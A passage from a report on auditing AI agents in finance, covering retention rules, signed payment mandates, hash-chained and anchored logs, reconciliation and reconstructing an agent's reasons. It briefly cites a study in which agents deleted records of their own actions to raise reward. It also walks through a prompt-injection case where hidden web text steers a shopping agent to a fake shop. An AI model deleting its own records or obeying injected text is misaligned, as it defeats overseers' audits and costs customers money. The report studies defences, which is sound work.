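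No deployer has to meet these requirements yet. The act's bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Parliament and the Council agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

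### How long firms must keep records

The minimum periods vary from six months to ten years.

| Rule | Record | Minimum period | What an agent might leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Daily trade records, ledgers | Six years | The sale of 5,000 shares |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Order tickets, business communications | Three years | The client's email and the order the agent entered |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Supervisory procedures | Three years after the firm stops using them | Written limits on what the agent may do |
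| FINRA Rule 4511 | Records that FINRA requires without setting a period | Six years | Evidence for certain supervisory checks |
| EU and British investment rules | Orders and transactions | Five years | The code that identifies the algorithm behind a trade |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Logs of high-risk systems | Six months | A record of each credit assessment |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation of high-risk systems | Ten years after the system goes on the market | A description of the agent's design and tests |

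Six months is short for a log that someone may need in a dispute. If an applicant learns in the eighth month that an agent refused her loan because of a data error, the bank may still have the agent's design documents but not the record of her case. Banks may have to keep the logs longer, because the act makes these logs part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

The GDPR, by contrast, forbids firms to keep personal data for longer than they need it. A bank can comply with both the GDPR and record-keeping rules by linking each log to the decision it supports and deleting the log along with the record of that decision. It would have trouble justifying indefinite storage of everything an agent read.

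### Voluntary frameworks and one approved design

Singapore has written guidance specifically for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, and organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do. It asks them to:

- assess the risks in advance and limit the agent's tools and access accordingly
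- make people meaningfully accountable, with human approval at important points such as irreversible actions
- use technical controls and testing before and after launch
- give users the information and training they need to use agents responsibly

The framework also warns that people who approve an agent's actions may come to trust it too much. The framework is more practical than a general duty to supervise because it indicates where approvals should go, but it leaves each firm to decide which records would prove that an approval was real. Singapore's central bank has separately proposed AI risk guidelines for financial institutions, and these expressly cover agents.

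The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the G20 and other economies, included sound practices for financial firms' use of AI in its 2026 programme. Its recommendations aren't binding, but national regulators often adopt them. In earlier work on AI, the board warned about reliance on a small number of providers. Such reliance is a problem for audits as well as financial stability, because one provider's outage or lost logs could affect many banks' records at once.

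Ryt Bank, a Malaysian digital bank, lets customers ask for payments in ordinary language. *Banking Done Right* (2025), a paper by the system's developers, describes the system as the first regulator-approved deployment of conversational AI as a bank's main interface. One agent screens requests, a second identifies what the customer wants, a third prepares payments and a fourth answers questions. Fixed software checks constrain the agents, and the customer must confirm a payment before it goes through.

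Ryt Bank's language model runs on the bank's own infrastructure, which should make it easier for the bank to control the logs. The agents replace the menus and forms of a banking app, but the customer still takes the final step by confirming the payment, which also records the customer's approval. Ryt Bank's approval therefore gives little support to a bank that wants its agents to pay without asking.

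### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

British regulators have defended their approach as "technology-neutral, principles-based, and outcomes-focused", in the words of BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*. The main advantage of this approach is that a firm can't escape a duty by changing or renaming its tools. A brokerage owes a client the same care whether a clerk, a script or an AI agent enters the order.

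The history of Rule 17a-4 also supports the technology-neutral approach. In 1997, the SEC allowed brokers to store records electronically, but only in a format that could not be overwritten. It took the SEC 25 years to adopt an alternative. A rule written in 2026 around prompts and model versions might become outdated much sooner.

The argument for specific rules is that technology-neutral ones require a brokerage to supervise its agent but leave unclear whether it must keep the agent's drafts, its messages to other agents or a record of the model version. A cautious firm may therefore avoid agents, while a careless one may use them without logs, and neither learns what the regulator would have accepted until something goes wrong. The EU's more specific rules don't solve this for most of the actions this report covers, because they exclude payments and ordinary claims.

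The market access rule suggests a better way to write specific rules, which is to tie them to an action. It requires a control before an order is sent to an exchange, whether a person or a program sends it. A similar rule for business payments could require a fixed limit outside the agent and a record of the authority for each payment. Even that wouldn't be enough without testing, because the market access rule had been in force for about a year when Knight's unconnected limit failed.

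Regulators could also close some of the gaps with small amendments. The SEC could require the audit trail to identify the software that changed a record as well as the individual, much as the EU's transaction reports identify trading algorithms. This amendment wouldn't need to define an AI agent, and it would still work after the technology changes.

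## Signed mandates as proof of what an agent was allowed to do

When an AI agent buys something with a customer's card, the customer's bank can see the merchant and the amount but not what the customer told the agent to do. At an industry conference in November, banks discussed how they might check those instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Merchants, banks and card networks don't routinely share the instructions today. EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip-card standards, is working on a way for them to do so, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

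A signed mandate records the customer's instructions in a form that other parties can check for themselves. A digital signature is a code computed from a document and a private key, which only the signer should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that exactly this text was signed with that private key, because changing one character makes the check fail.

### Who signs and who checks

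Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The first version of AP2 had three mandates:

- The intent mandate sets the conditions for a purchase that the agent will make in the user's absence. The user signs it.
- The cart mandate lists the exact goods and price. The merchant signs it first, as a promise to fulfil the order, and then the user signs.
- The payment mandate tells the bank and the card network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

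AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, released in April 2026, rearranges these into a checkout mandate for what the customer buys and a payment mandate for how she pays. Each starts as an open mandate, which contains only conditions. A closed mandate covers one purchase.

Suppose a customer tells her agent to buy "running shoes, under $120, by Friday" and then goes to work. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out what should happen:

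1. The agent drafts two open mandates. One lists acceptable shoes and, if she wants, acceptable shops. The other sets the highest price, the card and the dates.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary software and not by an AI model, shows her the terms. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates with her key. The mandates include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
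3. The agent finds a pair of shoes, and the merchant signs a checkout record with the item and price.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates with its own key. Both contain a hash of the checkout record, a short fingerprint that ties the payment to this purchase.
5. The credential provider, such as her digital wallet, checks the payment against her limits and releases a payment token.
6. The merchant checks the goods against her conditions, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase.
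7. The merchant and the processor each sign a receipt.

If the user is present for the purchase, she signs the closed mandates herself and no open mandates are needed. Either way, ordinary code must perform the checks and reject any condition it doesn't recognise.

In step 2, AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign with its own key in place of the customer, after showing her the terms. A merchant may accept that signature, but in a dispute between the customer and the provider, it proves only that the provider recorded her consent. A signature from a key on her own phone, vouched for by her bank, would be better evidence.

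AP2 also leaves part of the banks' original problem unsolved to protect privacy. The wallet and the card network receive the payment mandate, but only the merchant and the agent hold the checkout mandate, so her bank may know about the $120 limit without knowing that she wanted running shoes. In a dispute, someone has to obtain both mandates and confirm that their hashes match. AP2 doesn't specify how the bank would obtain the checkout mandate or how long anyone must keep it.

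### Four pairs of running shoes

The table shows how the customer's mandate would apply to four purchases. In the last two, hidden text on a web page steers the agent to a fake shop.

| Purchase | Does it pass the checks? | What the mandate settles |
|---|---|---|
| A $135 pair | No | The agent exceeded its limit |
| A $115 pair, paid for on Friday and delivered the next Wednesday | Yes | The payment met the terms, but perhaps not her wish |
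| A $119 pair from the fake shop, with no list of approved shops | Yes | The payment met the terms, but not why the agent chose the shop |
| The same pair, with a list of approved shops | No | The agent had no authority to buy there |

The $135 pair is the easy case. The wallet should not release a token, and if the payment goes through anyway, the signed limit shows that someone failed to check it. The limit applies to the final total, so a $115 pair with $10 postage also exceeds it.

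Even a price limit can be misread. AP2 defines the maximum in whole cents, so "under $120" becomes 11,999, but the example in its documentation gives a maximum of "100.50", which looks like dollars. Software that confuses the two units could read a limit of $120 as $1.20 or $12,000.

The late pair of shoes satisfies every field in the mandate because AP2's date condition covers when the agent pays, and its standard conditions don't include a delivery date. Even if she wanted the shoes for a race on Saturday, the mandate would support the merchant in a dispute. Developers can add new conditions, but someone has to think of them before the purchase.

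The mandate has no field for "running shoes" either, so the agent has to turn the phrase into a list of product codes for her to approve. If it lists a fashion trainer and she signs without noticing, the mandate is evidence against her. According to the dispute guide in the first version of AP2, if the agent picks the wrong item and the user approves the final cart, her signature shows that she accepted it. If the agent buys the item without her approving the cart, the difference between the intent mandate and the purchase is evidence that the agent broke her instructions.

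**The fake shop** is a case of prompt injection. AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent these attacks, so it treats every AI agent as a potential attacker and relies on the signed conditions to limit the damage. If those conditions include a list of approved shops, the merchant check or the wallet should stop the payment. Without a list, she could lose $119. The thief's shop can sign a checkout record just as an honest shop can, so her best argument is probably that the shoes never arrived, which doesn't depend on the mandate.

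She could also lose more than $119 if the hijacked agent reuses the open mandate at other fake shops. AP2 requires the ordinary software around the agent to prevent this, but says only that wallets and card networks "may" reject overlapping mandates. If the wallet accepted each open mandate only once, the agent couldn't get around that limit.

The parts distributor that paid $48,200 to a thief would have needed a mandate that included the supplier's bank account number and required a new signature to change it. AP2 identifies a payee by name, an ID and sometimes a website, but not by bank account.

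### What the card networks' schemes prove

A merchant can learn three separate things about an agent: that a network has registered it, that the user consented, and that the purchase matched the user's instructions. The card networks differ in how much weight they give each one.

| Scheme | Registered agent | User's consent | Match with the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes, through the agent's signature | Not from that signature alone | No |
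| Mastercard's Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | Yes, through Agent Pay | Yes, through the user's signature | Amount, payee and merchant |
| American Express's ACE | Less central than the cardholder's enrolment | Yes, through authentication and controls in the Amex app | Spending limits and merchant preferences |

Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help merchants tell shopping agents from malicious bots. An approved agent signs its requests to the merchant's website, and the merchant checks the signature against a public key. This check is useful before a sale, but it doesn't stop an approved agent from buying the wrong item. Visa's wider programme, Visa Intelligent Commerce, separately lets customers set spending limits.

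Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), developed with Google, focuses on the customer's instructions and describes three layers of credentials. First, the card issuer or another credential provider issues a credential for the customer's key that lasts about a year. The customer then signs her instructions, which last between 24 hours and 30 days if the agent will act alone. Finally, the agent signs the purchase itself with a credential that expires after about five minutes.

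Software checks the amount, payee and merchant under this scheme, but the brand, colour and size are only for information. If the customer asks for blue shoes in size 9 and the agent buys red ones in size 7, the record may help her in a dispute, but the checks wouldn't necessarily stop the sale. AP2 can be stricter if the merchant gives each size its own product code.

In Mastercard's announcement of the scheme, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) promises "a clear audit trail" for disputes. But the specification leaves dispute resolution out of scope, so a clear record of the instructions doesn't determine who pays.

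American Express's Agentic Commerce Experiences (ACE) kit gives agents payment tokens that work only within the cardholder's limits, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*. The company has also introduced Amex Agent Purchase Protection, which extends its safeguards to purchases made by agents. Amex can offer this more easily than Visa or Mastercard because it often issues the card as well as running the network.

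### Uptake in late 2026

Agents already shop for people on a large scale, but it is unclear how many of their purchases carry a signed mandate. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) cites Meta's report that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent and that purchases averaged over $200. Ten million Americans downloaded the app in 40 days. Visa announced live agent transactions in July. However, Mastercard reports that only one in ten people are willing to let an agent complete a purchase autonomously.

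The standards are unfinished. In April 2026, Google and Mastercard gave AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, and a FIDO working group will develop them further, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. Both were still early drafts at the time. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, sees the two as complementary, with AP2 defining what the user allows and Verifiable Intent proving it. AP2's sample programs use imitation payment companies, so developers can try them without moving money.

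Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International launched a joint "Know-Your-Agent" framework in September to identify and verify agents, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). Each company keeps its own risk controls. EMVCo has asked for comments on its draft. Merchants probably shouldn't wait for one protocol to prevail, since several are expected to coexist, according to PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026). That may complicate disputes, because a bank could receive instructions in different formats from different agents.

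### When one agent hires another

The customer's assistant might pass the job to a specialist shopping agent, which asks a third agent to find discounts. By then, "running shoes, under $120, by Friday" may have become "sports shoes, maximum $120", with no deadline. *Intent Security* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, calls this "intent drift" and lists it among the risks of passing instructions between systems.

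A chain of signed mandates can prevent some of this drift. Each agent passes on the customer's original mandate along with its own, and may tighten her conditions but not loosen them. The second agent could lower the limit to $100, but if it raised the limit to $150, a wallet that checked the whole chain would reject the purchase. The chain also has to track total spending, because if the assistant gives two agents the full limit each, they could spend almost $240 between them. Version 0.2 of AP2 leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another out of scope.

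Research on delegation began before most of these payment schemes. South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed extending the protocols that let people log in to one website through another. Their credentials would identify the user, the agent and the authority the user gave it. They also proposed translating instructions in ordinary language into access rules that an auditor can inspect. The translation can be wrong, so the problem of the running shoes remains.

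Later proposals also try to verify the agent itself. IETF's *Agentic JWT Protocol* (2025) computes a checksum from the agent's instructions, tools and settings, which could show that someone had changed them since the user gave her approval. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) would run the agent in protected hardware, which would provide evidence that its reasoning process had not been tampered with. Neither would necessarily expose the fake shop, because an agent that nobody has tampered with can still follow instructions hidden in a web page.

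### Cancelling a mandate

Suppose the customer finds shoes in a local shop on Wednesday and no longer needs the agent to buy any. The mandate she signed remains valid until it expires. AP2 recommends the shortest practical expiry time and advises shopping agents to let users manage their active mandates, but AP2 doesn't define a way to tell every wallet and merchant that she has cancelled one. If the agent's software ignores her cancellation, a wallet that receives only a valid signature may still pay.

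One solution is a status list, on which the issuer of a credential marks it as cancelled. The wallet checks the list before it releases any money. A 2026 draft submitted to the IETF includes such a list and a limit on how many times agents can delegate a task.

A dated entry on a status list would also help a customer whose bank requires her to prove that she withdrew the agent's access, as Wells Fargo now does. Until such lists are common, she should cancel the agent's payment token and tell the bank directly. Telling the bank counts as notice under Regulation E.

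### Do mandates shift losses to users?

A merchant can use a signed mandate against a customer who orders shoes, receives them and then falsely denies the purchase. But the merchant can also use it against an honest customer whose agent made a poor choice within her limits. A broader mandate covers more such choices. Someone who signs "whatever we need for the holiday, up to $3,000" can't foresee which hotel, airline or refund terms the agent will accept.

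Defenders of mandates can reply that customers should sign narrower ones. A $120 limit, one approved shop and a two-day expiry leave little room for an expensive surprise. Merchants can also ask the customer to confirm an unclear order. In an example from AP2's first version, an agent has a $1,000 budget for two concert tickets near the stage. If three sets of seats fit, the merchant can sell the customer the cheapest or ask her to pick. But asking may lose the sale, which gives the merchant a reason not to do it. And customers who have to approve many narrow mandates may stop reading them.

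Purchase protection covers losses that limits don't prevent. Its value to the customer depends on whether it covers cases like the late shoes, where every field matches and the mandate supports the merchant. PYMNTS reported that a New York enforcement attorney would go further and make AI providers bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That would help with the $135 pair, but it would help with the late pair only if "instructions" includes the customer's original request as well as the fields she signed. The agent's provider should therefore keep her original request with the mandate, so an adjudicator can see what the agent left out when it drafted the terms.

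## Logs that an outsider can rely on

A mandate shows what the principal allowed an agent to do, and a log shows what the agent then did. The deployer usually runs the system that writes the log, and may also be the party that the log's contents could harm most. An auditor, a supplier or a judge therefore needs to know whether the log is detailed enough, whether anyone has changed it, and whether it covers everything the agent did.

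### One action, written out

A usable record of an action includes the principal, the agent and its model version, the mandate, the inputs the agent received, the tool call with its parameters, any policy check, any approval, the result and the time. The parts distributor that paid $48,200 to a thief needs two such records, one for the payment and one for its agent's earlier change to the supplier's bank details, where the damage began. The table shows both records, with invented dates and account numbers.

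| Field | Change of bank details | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The distributor | The distributor |
| Agent and model version | Accounts-payable agent 3.2, with the model's name and release | The same |
| Mandate | None that mentions bank details | Pay approved invoices of up to $50,000 |
| Inputs seen | The forged email, with its full headers | The invoice and the supplier file as it stood that morning |
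| Tool call | Edit supplier: replace account 4471 with account 9026 | Pay $48,200 to account 9026 for invoice 2217 |
| Policy check | None | Amount within the limit |
| Approval | None | The manager approved the invoice on 5 March |
| Result | Supplier file updated | Payment accepted, with the bank's reference number |
| Time | 9 March, 10:14 | 30 March, 09:00 |

An investigator with both records could find the cause in minutes. The supplier's account was 4471 when the manager approved the invoice, but the agent paid account 9026.

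This comparison depends on having the account numbers. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that one draft standard for agent authorisation requires logs to include the requested action but does not require details such as the recipient. Zhao also wants each approval tied to those details. In Zhao's example, a firm says that a person approves every external email. The agent's chat window shows a confirmation for one email, but the server that issues permissions has no approval on record for that recipient and attachment, so the firm's claim fails. If the distributor had tied the manager's approval to account 4471, the payment to 9026 would have had no valid approval, and ordinary software could have blocked it.

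### How a hash chain exposes changes

A hash, the short fingerprint of a piece of data, changes completely if one character of the data changes. In a hash chain, each hash depends on the current record and on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is record number i, H is the hash function and h(0) is a fixed starting value. The next table shows three of the distributor's records, with invented four-character hashes instead of the usual 64-character ones.

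| i | Record r(i) | Hash h(i) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March: supplier's account changed to 9026 | H(h(0), r(1)) = 7c1e |
| 2 | 30 March: $48,200 paid to 9026 | H(7c1e, r(2)) = b04a |
| 3 | 30 March: payment notice emailed | H(b04a, r(3)) = e95d |

Suppose an employee adds the words "after call-back" to record 1. An auditor who recomputes its hash gets 2f88 instead of 7c1e and knows someone has changed the record. If the employee also replaces 7c1e with 2f88, the second hash no longer matches. To hide the edit, she has to recalculate every later hash, which she can do if she controls the whole log. The chain will then end in a hash other than e95d, but only someone who already has e95d from another source can tell.

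The same is true if she deletes records 2 and 3. Record 1 and its hash still form a valid chain, and nothing in the chain shows how long it should be. To detect the deletion, the auditor needs a copy of e95d stored where the employee can't reach it.

Suppose the tool that edits supplier details never writes to the log. The payment becomes record 1, the notice becomes record 2, and every hash is correct. The numbering has no gap, and a copy of the latest hash doesn't reveal the missing edit because it covers the same incomplete log.

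*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test of a log for AI agents. The check caught forged signatures and changes to an entry's identity, model, time or tool, but it did not catch entries deleted from the end of the log.

Signing each record makes it harder for an employee to rewrite the log, because they also need the signing key. But a signature gives little protection against the company itself if the company holds the key.

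### Agent Flight Recorder

Placing the latest hash outside the deployer's control is called anchoring. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a prototype that anchors an agent's log in four steps:

1. Software between the agent and its tools records each action in eight fields: the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, what actually ran, what changed, the sources the agent had read, the software versions, and who delegated the task.
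2. Each record includes the hash of the one before it.
3. After every 100 records, the software combines their hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree. An auditor can confirm that a record belongs to the batch by using seven other hashes, without reading the other 99 records.
4. The software links the batch's hash to the previous batch's and publishes the result on a public blockchain. The records themselves stay private.

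The researchers then tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated actions at ten positions, including the last two. A plain log revealed none of the tampering. A hash chain revealed every reordering, but it missed an edit or deletion of the final record, because no later record contained that record's hash. The batch hashes revealed those changes too. Only publication revealed a fork, in which an operator shows two parties different histories that are each valid on their own.

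With all the layers in place, the system caught every change. That result shows that the software works as designed, but it is weaker evidence of how the system would hold up against a determined attacker. Someone who takes over the agent's computer can write false records from then on, and can also rewrite any that the system hasn't yet anchored. At one action per second and 100 records per batch, the attacker could rewrite up to 100 seconds of history.

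Recording an action took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The researchers estimate that anchoring 100,000 records would cost $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

The separate fields also made the log easier to search. In a simulated prompt injection attack, a text search of the plain log for the relevant policy check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search of the structured log returned only the correct one. But the researchers made up both the incident and the searches, and they didn't compare their system with a commercial logging product.

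Most companies probably don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues think one is justified when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral record-keeper, as may happen when two companies' agents deal with each other. For internal audits, they think a hash chain is enough if it is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite. The distributor could email each day's last hash to its auditor.

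### Actions that never reached the log

An auditor finds unlogged actions by comparing the log with a record that someone else keeps. Accountants call this reconciliation. Suppose the agent's log for March contains 1,000 payments and the bank statement contains 1,002. The agent can't move money from the account without the bank, so the statement should include every payment, whether or not the agent logged it.

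The auditor matches log entries to the statement by reference number, amount and account. A thousand pairs agree, but two payments on the statement have no log entry. A clerk made one by hand, and the agent made the other while the logging software was down for ten minutes. Without the statement, the auditor could have missed the second payment even though the log's hash chain was intact.

Comparing totals isn't enough, because if the log omitted two real payments and included two that never happened, both documents would still show 1,002. Zhao therefore asks for each log entry to be checked against a record that the agent doesn't write and in which every relevant action must appear, and for each entry in that record to be checked against the log. A single payment missing from the log disproves a claim that the company logs every payment, but a perfect match supports the claim only if the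 auditor has statements for every account and card the agent could use.

To find the $48,200 loss, the auditor needs the supplier's own figures. Reconciling the log with the bank statement wouldn't expose it, because both show the payment to account 9026. The auditor could find an unlogged change of bank details by comparing the agent's log with the accounting software's edit history.

Some actions leave no reliable outside record. If one trusted counter numbers every action, missing numbers show which records are missing. Without such a counter, the number of unrecorded actions can be estimated. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) proposes a method also used to estimate hidden populations. Suppose the agent's log has 900 actions, a gateway's log has 800, and 720 appear in both. The gateway recorded 80% of the actions in the agent's log. If it also recorded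 80% of all actions, there were 1,000 in total. The two logs together contain 980, so about 20 actions are in neither.

Theodoro tested a version of this on real record loss, caused by repeatedly shutting down and restarting parts of the logging software. The method's 95% range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs had integrity problems. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to just under 90%, which is too low to show that the method met its target.

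The estimate relied heavily on a record of what the system looked like at the end. With only the two activity logs, the range was right in 10 of the 277 runs. In a simulation where the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that this final record couldn't show, the range contained the true number only 19% of the time but looked almost as precise as before. The method therefore suits faulty software better than deliberate concealment. Theodoro cites a study in which agents deleted records of their own actions, sometimes without being prompted, when doing so raised their reward.

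### Auditable Agents

Nian and colleagues turn their five audit questions into five properties that a company can measure:

- **Action recoverability** is the share of relevant actions in the record, and the share of necessary fields for each.
- **Lifecycle coverage** is how much of the surrounding process the record includes, such as retries, blocked attempts, approvals and handovers.
- **Policy checkability** is the share of rules that an auditor can apply using the record alone.
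- **Responsibility attribution** is the share of actions that an auditor can trace all the way from the user to the tool.
- **Evidence integrity** is a scale that runs from no protection through append-only and hash-chained records to signed ones.

If the distributor logged the payment but not the change of bank details, it would have recorded only half of the relevant actions. The log could still reach the top of the integrity scale if someone signed it, so a high integrity score is not evidence that the log is complete. Each company sets its own pass marks, and the paper gives no guidance on what they should be.

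The paper's evidence covers the periods before, during and after an agent's work. For the period before, the researchers use a scan of six prominent open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. The researchers argue that a system with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This evidence is indirect, because a tool can fail to check its input and still log every call. Commercial systems may also differ from public code.

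For the second, they use Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Aegis then writes a signed, hash-chained record of the decision. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, compared with 1 to 30 seconds for a typical model response. It stopped all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, a company whose agents make 10,000 harmless calls a day would get 120 false alarms a day.

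The third set of experiments tests what an auditor can learn when the logs are gone. The method comes from *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026). Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes which words the agent tends to choose. An auditor with the keys scores each stretch of the finished text against every key and looks for the points where the writing changes from one agent's to another's.

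The researchers tested the method on groups of four to six agents, arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. It assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. In a harder test that removed every mark of the agents' identities, it identified the right agent in 22% to 24% of cases, compared with at most about 4% for other methods.

This could help establish which of several agents wrote a paragraph in a letter refusing an insurance claim, as long as the company had set up the keys beforehand. It can't show whether the agent followed a rule, and it can't restore an altered record. The tests didn't include an attacker who rewrites the text to remove the signal. A bank transfer has no such text to analyse, so this method wouldn't help the distributor.

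The researchers made all three tools themselves and haven't yet run a complete audit of a single system. Their finding that keeping good records adds little delay is the most convincing, because other groups also measured delays far shorter than a model's response time. They propose that developers publish an "Auditability Card" with answers to six questions. Five cover the properties above, and the sixth is about what happens when logs go missing. When that happens with Aegis, an auditor has to rely on outside evidence.

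### The draft Agent Audit Trail

Companies can't easily combine logs that use different formats. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the IETF. Sharif submitted it as an individual and the IETF hasn't endorsed it, so a vendor that advertises logs in "the IETF format" would be following one person's proposal. The current version, from 19 August 2026, expires in February 2027.

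The draft requires 12 fields in every record, including the agent's identity and version, the action, its outcome and the previous record's hash. The August version adds a field for whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. For systems the EU classes as high-risk, it requires a record of the authorisation before any money moves and another of the result. A log written only afterwards can't prove that anyone checked the payment first.

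In the draft's worked example, an agent sends £500. Six records, all within 1.21 seconds, cover the start of the session, a sanctions check, its result, the decision to pay, the payment ten milliseconds later and the end of the session.

The example also leaves out evidence that a payment dispute would need. Sharif protects privacy by recording only a hash of a tool's parameters, so an investigator can read the amount but not the payee's account. A trail for the $48,200 payment would have the same gap unless the distributor stored the details separately. The fields for the model's name and any human involvement are optional, and the principal has no dedicated field.

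Each session also has its own hash chain. The closing record includes the expected number of records, so a shortened session looks unfinished. But someone could delete a whole session without breaking any other chain. The draft recommends storing each session's final hash in a separate system, which would expose the deletion.

The draft lets agents with weakly verified identities write their own records. For other agents, it recommends a separate program with its own signing key. IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), a rival draft, builds in this separation by having the platform that runs the log sign each record, so an agent can't forge its own trail. This doesn't protect against a deployer that runs the platform itself.

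### Records in other companies' hands

Even a careful deployer may hold only part of the audit trail. In the distributor's case, the agent's provider may have the exact model version and the results of any tools that ran on its servers. The email company has delivery records that could help show the message was forged, and the bank knows where the money went. The distributor can't count on getting any of this after a loss, when the provider may be a potential defendant.

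The distributor should secure the provider's records when it signs the contract. The contract should specify which records the provider keeps, for how long, how quickly it must hand them over and what happens to them when the contract ends. It is safer still for the distributor to copy the records as they arrive, as a careful broker would.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), another individual draft at the IETF, describes how to join records from several companies. In one example, a user asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel.

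In this design, each company keeps its own records, and a shared identifier travels with the request. The records cover what the user asked for, what each agent did, what authority it passed on and any change in its permissions. An auditor collects the records with the same identifier and follows the request from one company to the next. If the user's agent had already asked the travel agency for business class, the mistake began with that agent. If it had asked for the cheapest fare, the auditor looks further along the chain.

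The design can't help if a company refuses to record what happened, or if all the companies collude. The auditor also has to obtain the records, but the draft mentions a common way to request them only as possible future work. The shared identifier also creates a privacy risk, because companies could use it to follow a person's activity across services. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service, or encrypting the identifier so that only an auditor can read it.

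### Long retention and privacy law

A log is most useful if it still exists when someone discovers a loss. The forged email reached the distributor on 9 March, and the supplier asked about its money on 20 April, 42 days later. If the distributor deleted its agent's inputs after 30 days, the email would be gone by then. A surviving hash could confirm that a copy from the email provider was genuine, but it couldn't recreate the message.

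Financial rules often require firms to keep records for years, while the GDPR limits how long they may keep personal data and gives people a right to have it erased. That right has exceptions, including for data that a firm must keep by law or needs for a legal claim, so a customer can't force a bank to erase the evidence in a payment dispute. If the agent read a whole mailbox, a sensible firm would keep the email that led to an action in its log and delete unrelated messages much sooner.

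Erasing a record breaks an ordinary hash chain, just as tampering does. One solution is to store the contents separately and chain only their hashes, as Agent Flight Recorder does. The company can then delete the contents without breaking the chain. A hash may still reveal personal data if the original is easy to guess. An eight-digit account number, for example, has only 100 million possible values, which a computer can try quickly. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to the contents before hashing, and deleting that value along with the contents.

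Agent Flight Recorder also encrypts each record with its own key, so an auditor can read three records without seeing the rest. In principle, the company could erase a record by destroying its key, but it would also have to destroy or replace the key for the whole batch, which the system can use to regenerate the record's key. It would have to do this without losing access to the other records. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies the GDPR, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown how to reconcile detailed audit records with data minimisation.

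Sharif's draft replaces an erased record with a "tombstone" that keeps the original's hash, its time, the type of action and the reason for deletion. Software that checks the chain then accepts the break. A dishonest deployer could therefore erase the record of the changed bank details and give privacy as the reason. To prevent this, each tombstone should identify the erasure request and the person who approved it, and someone outside the company should be able to check that the request was real.

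## Reconstructing why the agent acted, and what a human approval proves

A complete log of what an agent did may still not show why. Suppose the log for the homeowner's water damage claim shows that the insurer's agent read her photographs, the policy, her address and a note about an earlier claim, and then wrote that the pipe had leaked for months. Old staining in the photographs would be a good reason to deny the claim, but the log doesn't show whether the agent relied on the staining or on her address, which would not be a good reason.

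Payments have the same problem. A customer whose agent paid a thief may need to show that hidden text on a web page caused the payment. A log that lists the page among 30 others proves only that the agent opened it.

Investigators usually look for the reason an agent acted in the model's written reasoning, in a re-run of the case, or in the judgement of whoever approved the action. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks evidence about trading agents as an auditor would. Records from an exchange or broker come first, and the agent's own explanation comes last, on a level with what managers tell an auditor about their own company.

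### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or use a tool. Researchers call this text faithful if it includes what influenced the answer.

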